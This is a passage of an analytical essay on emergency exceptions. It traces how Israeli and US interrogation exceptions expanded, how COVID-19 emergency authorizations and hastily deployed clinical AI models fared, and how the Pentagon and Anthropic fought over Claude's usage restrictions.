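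That figure is an advocacy group's estimate. Israel denied that its methods amounted to torture, but Ginbar noted that the authorities did not deny using most of them routinely. In an affidavit reported in JTA's *High Court in Israel to Hear Petitions on Shaking Prisoners*, the head of the Shin Bet, Ami Ayalon, defended violent shaking as an essential part of the service's work. Many of the detainees may well have known something useful, since Israel faced thousands of attacks in these years, but it is much harder to believe that 850 people a year each held the only information that could stop a particular bomb.

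Judges hearing urgent cases found it hard to resist the state's account of the danger. In November 1996 the Supreme Court ordered the Shin Bet not to use force on a detainee, Muhammad Hamdan, and the service agreed. The next day the service asked the court to lift the order, saying Hamdan had information that could prevent attacks in the near future. The judges read secret material and lifted the order that evening. They added that they were not permitting anything illegal and had not decided what the law allowed.

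### The 1999 judgment and what survived it

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Israel held that the Shin Bet had no authority to shake prisoners, make them crouch on their toes, or tie them to a low, tilted chair with a sack over their heads and loud music playing. It also could not keep them awake in order to break them. One prisoner had died after being shaken, and the state called the death an extremely rare complication.

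The state had argued that if necessity could excuse an interrogator afterwards, superiors could tell interrogators in advance when it would apply. The court disagreed. Its president, Aharon Barak, wrote that necessity covers "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". A service that expects the same situation to recur needs rules, and only parliament could make rules that allowed force. One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, wanted to suspend the judgment for a year so that the state would not be helpless against a ticking bomb, but the other judges did not agree.

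However, the court accepted that an interrogator on trial might still plead necessity, and that the attorney general could draw up guidelines on when not to prosecute. It was also prepared to read "immediately" in the law as describing the interrogator's act rather than the danger. The defence could therefore apply even if a bomb was set to explode in days or weeks, as long as the danger was certain to materialise and there was no other way to prevent it. There is some logic to this, since police who wait may be unable to find a bomb due in three weeks. But a longer period also leaves more time for other methods, which makes it harder to show that only force would work.

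Seven weeks later the attorney general, Elyakim Rubinstein, issued guidelines under which he would consider not prosecuting an interrogator who had used reasonable means to prevent a concrete and serious danger when nothing else would work. A more distant danger required a stronger justification, and routine intelligence-gathering did not qualify. He would also consider which senior officials had approved the act, and he suggested that the service write its own rules for consulting them. The service wrote these rules and kept them secret.

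The court applied this arrangement in 2017 to As'ad Abu Ghosh, a Hamas explosives expert whom the Shin Bet had interrogated ten years earlier. After interrogators used "pressure techniques", Abu Ghosh revealed a bomb laboratory and named a man to whom he had given an explosive vest. Chachko (2017), in *‘Pressure Techniques’ and Oversight of Shin Bet Interrogations*, reports that this information helped the Shin Bet find the vest in Tel Aviv 17 days after the interrogation. Chachko concedes that there really was a ticking bomb, and the case is probably the best modern evidence for defenders of the ticking-bomb story.

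But unlike the suspect in the story, Abu Ghosh did not know that anyone had smuggled the vest into Israel, and it took information from other people to locate it. The judges also said the interrogators could have used the same methods without being convinced that he knew about that particular vest. Chachko thinks this sounds more like permission than an excuse. Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* adds that detainees had made hundreds of complaints over the years, with a handful of disciplinary cases but no criminal prosecutions of interrogators. When superiors approve an act beforehand and prosecutors never bring charges, the ban on advance permission has little effect in practice.

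A year later, the Supreme Court of Israel went further in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018). Firas Tbeish had been in detention for ten months when new intelligence suggested that he knew where Hamas had hidden more than ten weapons. The service believed that his associates planned to use them in an attack, but it did not know when. Interrogators used "special means" on him, and did so again three days later, partly because a lie-detector test suggested he was still holding something back. He told them about the weapons, and his information helped them get another prisoner to confess to planning a kidnapping.

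The judges ruled that necessity covered the interrogators. An intention to use the hidden weapons was enough, even if no date was known. In 1999 the court had referred to a danger certain to materialise, but Justice Yosef Elron accepted "a high degree of certainty". Justice Isaac Amit acknowledged that this was not a classic ticking bomb. Barak had described necessity as an improvised reaction, but Justice David Mintz said that it did not require a spontaneous act, so there was time to consult superiors.

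The judges sensibly allowed consultation because an interrogator sees only part of the intelligence, and a senior officer may know that force is unnecessary or may limit it. The court also noted that superiors could be prosecuted if they decided unreasonably. Requiring interrogators to decide alone would probably be more dangerous for prisoners. But a system with secret rules, senior approval and written records is no longer one person's response to an unexpected emergency.

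So the conditions for using force in Israel became looser, but interrogators seem to have used it on fewer people. The state told the court that interrogators now relied on necessity in only a "tiny percentage" of cases, and Amit agreed that both the methods and the circumstances in which they were used had changed since 1999. If the state is right, that would be a large improvement on 850 people a year, but it has published no count that would confirm this.

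### The United States after September 2001

According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the agency's lawyers drafted a memorandum in November 2001 that cited "the Israeli example" as a possible defence for torture that prevented imminent harm. Two years earlier, the Israeli court had ruled that necessity could not authorize force in advance.

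When the US Congress made torture abroad a crime in 1994, it did not do the same for cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Scheppele argues that this gap allowed President George W. Bush's administration to treat a few practices as torture and almost everything else as something milder. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers defined torture very narrowly, writing that physical pain counted only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. They added that an interrogator who did commit torture might be able to plead necessity or self-defence.

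In a second memorandum that day, the lawyers approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. These included slamming him against a flexible wall, keeping him awake, shutting him in a box, and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The lawyers relied on the CIA's assurance that its team was certain he was withholding information about planned attacks. They warned that their advice might not apply if the facts were different.

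The Senate committee found from the CIA's records that Abu Zubaydah's interrogation was less like a ticking-bomb case than it appeared, although it involved a named captive, a serious threat and an interrogation team that claimed to be certain. Before the harsh interrogation began, the CIA had left him in isolation for 47 days without questioning him, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent need to know. Interrogators then waterboarded him at least 83 times. He revealed no plans for new attacks in the United States, and the team concluded that he had none to reveal. It still recommended the operation as a "template" for interrogating other important captives.

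In 2004 the Justice Department withdrew the extreme definition of torture, but said that its conclusions about particular techniques would stand. In May 2005, less than three years after approving the use of force on one man, it issued new memoranda approving thirteen techniques for a class of "high-value" detainees. A prisoner could qualify by knowing of an imminent attack or by having helped to plan attacks, so most techniques no longer required imminent danger. The CIA kept that requirement for waterboarding.

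The committee counted 119 people in CIA detention between 2002 and 2008, and concluded that the agency had used its "enhanced" techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the government's own standard for detention, which required a person to pose a serious continuing threat or to be planning terrorism. One of the 26 was a man with an intellectual disability whom the CIA held to pressure a relative.

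The committee also found that interrogators had used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without approval from headquarters. In Afghanistan, the CIA put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of a secret prison. A detainee there, Gul Rahman, died in November 2002, probably of cold, after staff left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor, treatment that the August memorandum did not authorize.

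### Did the programme stop attacks?

The CIA had defended the programme to the White House, Congress and the public by citing thwarted plots and captured terrorists. The committee's staff checked the 20 examples the agency had used most often or most prominently, and concluded that all of them were wrong in some fundamental respect. In some, the prisoners' information had played no part in the success. In others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

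The CIA credited its interrogation techniques, for example, with exposing Jose Padilla, an American whom officials accused of planning to explode a radioactive bomb. But Abu Zubaydah had described Padilla to agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in April 2002, more than three months before the CIA began using the approved techniques.

In its 2013 response, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme and that some of its statements about the results had been inaccurate. However, it insisted that prisoners who underwent the techniques had given information that helped to stop attacks and capture terrorists. The agency said it was unknowable whether other methods would have produced the same information.

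The committee's Republican minority objected more strongly and had no doubt that the programme had saved lives. They complained that the staff had worked from documents without interviewing the CIA officers involved, who might have explained what the cables left out. The majority answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical, and that they had transcripts of interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The minority pointed out that the investigation had ended before the committee voted on the report in December 2012. They also disputed the Padilla example, saying it was misleading to present Abu Zubaydah's answers to the FBI as the result of gentle questioning when he had already gone without sleep for much of several days.

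The lack of interviews is a weakness, particularly for judging why a prisoner talked. It matters less for establishing dates, and many of the committee's findings depend on the order of events. The minority's point about sleep also weakens the claim that ordinary questioning was enough, but it doesn't show that waterboarding was necessary.

The CIA and the committee disagree partly about what counts as success. The CIA may fairly say that information confirming an existing lead can be valuable to an analyst. But the ticking-bomb argument also requires that no other method would have worked in time. The CIA says it cannot know whether that is true, and the committee cannot prove that another method would have worked.

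### How much of the spread the exceptions caused

Some Israeli interrogators would surely have beaten prisoners in 1990 whatever the Landau Commission had written in 1987. The commission wrote that the Shin Bet had had internal instructions limiting physical force since the years after the 1967 war, so the commission was regulating an existing practice. Then the Intifada brought many more prisoners and great pressure for quick results, but no matching increase in interrogators. The State Comptroller of Israel saw this as a powerful temptation to break the rules.

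Breaches of the rules are also hard to interpret. A defender of limited force could say that they show a failure of enforcement, not a fault in the exception. That is fair for interrogators who ignored clear limits, but less convincing for the managers who added methods and removed conditions, because they used the permission system itself to extend the exception.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many prisoners interrogators used force on before 1987, so there is no simple way to compare the periods before and after. An AI company that allows emergency waivers could avoid this problem by recording every waiver and every refusal from the start.

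The change after 1999 offers some indirect evidence. A second, much deadlier Intifada began in 2000, so the pressure to use force presumably increased. If interrogators still used force far less than before, the earlier permission had probably been responsible for much of the earlier use. But this inference depends on the state's own account of how rarely interrogators used force.

The American evidence is somewhat better because the order of events is clearer. The CIA had no network of secret prisons before September 2001, and its psychologists adapted its interrogation techniques from a military course that trained American troops to resist torture. In a 2008 report, the Senate Armed Services Committee traced similar methods through the armed forces. Stripping prisoners, putting them in stress positions and frightening them with dogs appeared in Iraq only after officials approved these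 methods for Afghanistan and the prison at Guantánamo Bay. This suggests that the approvals spread the methods, since soldiers acting on their own would probably not have invented the same ones.

Other American abuses are harder to attribute to the memoranda. Luban wrote in 2005 that American interrogators had beaten at least five captives to death, and perhaps more than twenty. No legal opinion had authorized fatal beatings, and such killings happen in many wars through anger, poor training or a lack of supervision. The memoranda may have contributed by suggesting that the old limits no longer applied, but nobody knows how many of the deaths would have happened without them.

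No one can observe what frightened officials would have done under an absolute ban. Dershowitz could argue that they would have tortured people anyway and hidden it better. The records also come from two countries where interrogators used force widely enough to attract major investigations. An exception that someone used once and then forgot, as in the German kidnapping of 1988, leaves much less evidence. Israel and the United States therefore show that a narrow exception can become a practice within a few years, even in a democracy with active courts, but not how often that happens.

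## The COVID-19 pandemic: medical products and AI tools released in a hurry

The COVID-19 pandemic was clearly an emergency. By May 2022 it had officially killed more than 6 million people, so the first premise of the emergency argument held for anyone offering a test, drug, vaccine or algorithm. But these products went through very different amounts of review before people used them, which makes 2020 a good year for studying how much review can safely be skipped in an emergency.

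### Emergency use authorization

A company normally has to give the FDA substantial evidence from controlled trials that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. An emergency use authorization lets the agency accept weaker evidence. Congress created this power after the attacks of September 2001, mainly with biological and chemical weapons in mind.

According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the secretary of health, defense or homeland security must first determine that an emergency exists, and the health secretary must then declare that it justifies emergency use authorizations. The FDA can then authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no approved alternative is adequate and available. The FDA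 can revoke the authorization when these conditions no longer hold.

Most of the emergency argument's premises appear in this list, but saying that a product "may be effective" is weaker than saying it would help. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) describes this standard as lower than the one for ordinary approval. In 2020 the FDA decided that a few small studies of a malaria drug met it, and that vaccine trials with tens of thousands of volunteers did too. The law set only a minimum, and officials chose how much more evidence to require.

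### Antibody tests: sale first, review later

The FDA at first did not apply even that minimum to antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. Many people hoped these tests would show who was immune and could safely go back to work. On 16 March 2020 the agency said companies could sell them without an authorization if they had validated the tests themselves and notified the FDA, according to RAPS's *CDER officials dissect early pandemic test guidance*. Within two weeks 37 manufacturers had said they planned to sell tests, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws*.

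Price, Sachs and colleagues wrote on 4 May 2020, in *How is regulatory policy influencing the development and marketing of antibody testing*, that recent evaluations had often found antibody tests inaccurate. In one evaluation, researchers in California tried a dozen tests on blood donated before the pandemic, so it could not contain antibodies to the new virus. The worst test gave false positives for about 16 per cent of the samples.

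Few people had yet had COVID-19, so false positives could easily outnumber true ones. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had been infected, a test that detected 90 per cent of infections would find 45 of them.

| Uninfected people the test correctly clears | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 45 | 152 | 77% |
| 95% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 99.5% | 45 | 5 | 10% |

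Someone with a false positive would feel well and might stop taking precautions. Neither they nor the manufacturer would have reason to notice the mistake.

On 4 May the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply for authorization, and asked for tests that detected at least 90 per cent of past infections and came back negative for at least 95 per cent of uninfected people. Removing the bad tests took much longer than letting them in. By February 2021 the agency had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*.

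That month Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for tests, called the March policy flawed in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They said that, in hindsight, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review. They acknowledged that other factors may have contributed, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen", as quoted in MD+DI's *FDA Lays Out Flaws*. MedTech Dive reports that they also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

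### Hydroxychloroquine: authorized in March, revoked in June

Hydroxychloroquine had already been reviewed for other uses, and doctors had prescribed it for decades against malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized it and the related drug chloroquine for a new use, treating adults and heavier adolescents who were in hospital with COVID-19 and could not join a clinical trial.

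In a memorandum that June, the FDA (2020) listed the evidence it had relied on. The drugs had stopped the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report on 100 patients in China said chloroquine helped but did not specify what the comparison group received. A French study of 20 treated patients found that the virus cleared faster in them than in a comparison group, but the researchers had not assigned patients to the groups at random. The agency also reasoned that the side effects were well known, that hospital staff could watch for them, and that doctors were already using the drugs widely.

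Politics also influenced the authorization. Rick Bright, who ran the government agency that had formally requested it, later described it as a compromise to "rein in" the Trump administration's promotion of the drug, according to BioPharma Dive.

The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. The main reason was RECOVERY, a large British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Among roughly 4,700 patients, 25.7 per cent of those who took hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, against 23.5 per cent of those who received only usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. A smaller randomized trial, with 150 patients, found that the drug did not clear the virus any faster. Doctors also kept reporting serious heart problems in patients who took the drug.

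The FDA had a second reason, much of which it could have found in March. Earlier papers had compared the total amount of drug in the lungs with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. The agency's pharmacologists pointed out that only the drug circulating freely outside cells was comparable, and the authorized doses produced far too little of it. A dose high enough to stop the virus would have been toxic. This analysis required no new patients, so a somewhat longer review at the start might have caught the problem. A trial would still have been needed to test whether the drugs helped by calming the immune system.

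### Vaccines: emergency authorization after full-sized trials

The FDA used the same legal power for vaccines but demanded far more evidence, partly because healthy people would take them. In June 2020 it told manufacturers that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, and in October it asked for safety data on half of the volunteers for at least two months after their final dose.

Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned about 43,000 volunteers to receive either their vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with COVID-19 a week or more after the second dose, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. Since the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December 2020. It authorized Moderna's a week later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers in which 185 people fell ill on the placebo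 and 11 on the vaccine.

Researchers had published the virus's genetic sequence only eleven months before, and vaccines usually take years to develop. Companies saved much of that time by overlapping stages of testing that they would normally run one after another. Governments paid them to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. Trials also finished sooner because the virus was so widespread that enough volunteers caught it within a few months.

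Regulators mainly gave up long follow-up, and this did some harm. In February 2021 the FDA authorized a third vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, after a trial with about 40,000 volunteers. In April officials paused its use because six of the nearly 7 million people who had received it had developed a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. They lifted the pause ten days later with a warning, and in 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another one.

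Waiting longer before authorization would probably not have revealed the clotting disorder. If 20,000 people take a vaccine and none suffers a particular harm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 20,000, or 1 in 6,700. The clotting disorder was far rarer than that. Monitoring after release detected it, and by then Americans had two other vaccines to choose from.

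### The cost of waiting

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 worldwide in their first year. In 2025 a group led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University, using more conservative assumptions, put the figure at about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024. On either estimate, waiting for the Pfizer vaccine's full approval, which came in August 2021, would have been a very serious mistake, and the emergency exception was plainly justified.

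Some critics think even December was too late. Pfizer applied on 20 November, and roughly 40,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in the three weeks before the FDA decided. Britain had authorized the same vaccine on 2 December. But few doses existed then, and protection takes a couple of weeks to develop, so a faster decision would have saved only a fraction of those lives.

Researchers might have saved more time earlier in the year. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the virus naturally. Opponents objected that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and that results from a few healthy young people might not apply to the elderly. Such trials also took longer to arrange than their supporters had hoped. Britain began the first one, with 36 volunteers,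 in March 2021, when the vaccines were already in use.

The complaint about slowness is strongest for the tests that detect a current infection. In February 2020 the test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was found to be faulty, and other laboratories needed the FDA's permission before they could use their own. The United States could therefore test very few people while the virus was spreading. At the end of the month the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their tests before it had reviewed them, provided that the laboratories had validated the tests and applied for authorization within 15 working days. RAPS's *CDRH officials reflect on COVID diagnostics approach* reported later that year that the FDA had authorized 243 tests, nearly 200 of which detected the virus's genetic material.

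Using a test before its review was a sensible answer to one shortage, but a very similar policy two weeks later filled the market with bad antibody tests. The laboratories allowed to do this in February already knew the method and had to submit their results within weeks. The antibody policy was open to any company that sent a notice and set no deadline for a review. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, written by lawyers who worked with test companies, describes both the obstacles facing companies with new tests and the damage done by "bad actors".

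### AI models for a new disease

AI developers did not need a regulator's permission to publish a model, and hospitals often did not need permission to use one. Thousands of researchers began working on AI tools for COVID-19.

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) was a running review of models that predicted who had the disease or who would become seriously ill. By April 2020 Wynants and colleagues had found 66 models, rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, and recommended none. Here "bias" means that the methods used to build or test a model probably make it look better than it is.

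The final version of the review, from July 2022, covers 731 models or tests of models published up to February 2021. Of the 606 that concerned prognosis, the reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too little data. A typical new model drew on 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome the model was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model easily picks up accidental features of one group of patients that do not hold for the next. Researchers also mishandled missing data in nearly half of the 606 and did not validate 96 of them at all. About four in ten of the new models were nonetheless available as web calculators, score sheets or other tools that a doctor could have used the same day.

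A few models were good. The QCovid models, which predict who in the general population is most likely to die of COVID-19 or need hospital care for it, used records from millions of people. In February 2021 the English authorities used QCovid to add about 1.7 million people to the list of people advised to stay at home, and gave many of them earlier access to vaccination. Researchers could build a sound model during the emergency, at least where a health service already had the records.

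Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212. They examined 61 in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The version published in 2021 covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion, according to the University of Cambridge (2021).

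Many of the mistakes were basic. In 16 of the 61 papers, the X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from a collection of children aged one to five with pneumonia. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well just by telling adults from children. Other researchers tested for such shortcuts by removing the lungs from the images, and a model could still tell which collection an image came from, in some cases almost perfectly. Roberts and colleagues also describe "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. One team unknowingly tested its model on a set that included the images used in training.

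Roberts and colleagues attribute some of this to the urgency of the pandemic. Most of the 2,212 papers were off topic, and the reviewers excluded many others for poor documentation, including several they thought were of high quality. So the review does not show that all 2,212 described useless models, as people sometimes say. A badly documented model might work, but a hospital would have no good way of knowing.

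### A deterioration score in use before validation

Hospitals did put one unvalidated tool to wide use. The Deterioration Index, a model from the large American electronic health records supplier Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of becoming critically ill. Epic had not built it for COVID-19, but by late April 2020 dozens of hospitals were using it on patients with the disease while many were still trying to find out whether it worked for them, according to a report by the medical news site STAT, summarized in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). Hospitals would normally have tested it on hundreds of patients first. Epic was already promoting the model for the pandemic in *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), which quoted a doctor as saying it was helping to save lives.

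The University of Michigan's hospital had a strong case for hurrying. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that the hospital's managers expected at least three times as many patients as they had beds, and were preparing a field hospital in an indoor running track. They needed to know which patients were stable enough to go there. Two weeks before the field hospital was due to open, they chose Epic's score as the best tool available, although no peer-reviewed study had shown how well it worked.

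They also had researchers check it. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, followed 392 COVID-19 admissions from March to May 2020, of which 103 ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The index scored 0.79 on the usual measure for such models, which is the chance that a patient who gets worse receives a higher score than one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Of the patients the index put in the highest-risk group, 74 per cent got worse, but that group included only 39 per cent of all those who got worse, so a doctor who relied on it as an alarm would have missed about 60 of the 103.

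The researchers also looked for a score low enough to mark a patient as safe to move. Ninety per cent of patients who scored below the best threshold they found avoided intensive care. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on such tools, did not think that was good enough, because one in ten would have become critically ill after being moved to a running track. The expected surge of patients never came, so the hospital did not have to use the score this way. Its rapid response teams instead used it as one sign of which patients to check on, which was much less risky.

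Some hospitals did not feel forced to adopt AI tools. Reuter contacted 80 hospitals, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision systems in the pandemic. Duke Health and UC San Francisco Health were among those that declined to use them. Erich Huang of Duke doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would suit the next month's.

Later studies are mixed. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested the index on 13,737 patients and found that, when judged over a whole hospital stay, it was poor at distinguishing patients who deteriorated from those who did not. It also did worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026)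 combined seven studies of the index, covering about 543,000 hospital stays, and found an average score of 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. On COVID-19 patients alone, the index scored about 0.8 in two Michigan samples but only 0.63 in another sample of 500 patients.

In Michigan, at least, the index worked about as well on COVID-19 as on other diseases, so defenders of the hospitals could fairly say the gamble succeeded. But Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why nobody should have counted on that. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for it, while Patel and colleagues found an average of 0.65. A hospital choosing between the two models in 2020 could not have told from Epic's figures which would work well in practice. These studies also measure only how well the scores predict, so they cannot show whether giving doctors the scores helped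 patients.

### Why some fast decisions worked

Good and bad decisions alike were made quickly. The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patients in March 2020, the same month the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, and had a result on that drug in early June. On 16 June the trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators, and British hospitals adopted the drug at once. Patients received treatment throughout the trial. Assigning it at random added very little time and let doctors learn from each case.

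An epidemic makes testing easier than usual because it supplies so many cases. This weakens the claim that review would take longer than the time available, and it applied to AI as much as to drugs. One hospital planned a randomized trial of its own COVID-19 alerts that would take four to six weeks, according to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests the Value of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. A hospital without the staff for a trial could at least run a model silently, as Patel and colleagues recommend, and compare its scores with patients' outcomes before any doctor acts on them. Michigan had 392 suitable admissions in about ten weeks.

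This approach is less useful in a one-off emergency. A company deciding whether to release a model to counter a cyberattack tonight cannot run a randomized trial across many attacks, and it may have to use the model to find out whether it works.

It also helped when someone could refuse a particular product and withdraw it later. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine by name, for specified patients, and could end the authorization with a letter. It had allowed antibody tests as a whole category, and the number of claimants grew more than fourfold in a month. Gregory Fried feared this pattern for torture, where an exception spreads because so many people can say it covers them. The deterioration score had no regulator, so each hospital had to notice any failure itself.

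The vaccines worked better than most experts had hoped, so a vaccine that disappointed is a fairer test of the process. The German company CureVac used the same basic technology as Pfizer and Moderna. In a trial with about 40,000 volunteers, its vaccine prevented only 48 per cent of cases, and in 2021 the company withdrew it from European review before any regulator had authorized it. If companies had been free to sell vaccines on the terms the FDA gave to antibody tests, CureVac could already have been selling it for months.

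## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the hypothetical missile attack

In December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, used a hypothetical missile attack on the United States to argue over the terms of a contract he was negotiating with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The pandemic debates about skipping review, by contrast, took place during a real emergency.

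The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses".

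### Two accounts of one answer

Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and that Anthropic's models could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

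Other versions from the Pentagon differ in the details. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a defense official describes a single intercontinental missile and places the meeting in January. Michael later dated the meeting to 4 December in a sworn statement to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of their limits.

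Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Amodei told the Pentagon the same thing in person in February.

Michael has since confirmed part of Anthropic's account. In a podcast interview quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the company offered an exception when he described a Chinese hypersonic missile and another when he described a drone swarm. He objected that "exceptions doesn't work", because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

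Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic could have agreed to missile defence and still expected a call about autonomous uses that nobody had listed. But if it did offer the exception, as Michael's own account suggests, the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could keep any restrictions at all, not about missile defence.

### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

The dispute worsened in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all AI contracts. That month, American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had used the model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that a guardrail or a refusal might cut troops off during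 the next operation. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized for classified work, so the military had no ready substitute.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step it normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, pointed out that this would use emergency powers to settle a peacetime contract dispute.

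Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). Both beliefs can be true, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a customer who depends on it. But they call for opposite remedies, and the government seems to have dropped the second threat when it chose the first.

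On the 27th President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. The military was still using Claude in its war with Iran.

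Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in this case defines risk more broadly. The majority read the definition to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever their motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms.

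The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to the rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

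### Urgency as a reason to skip the hearing

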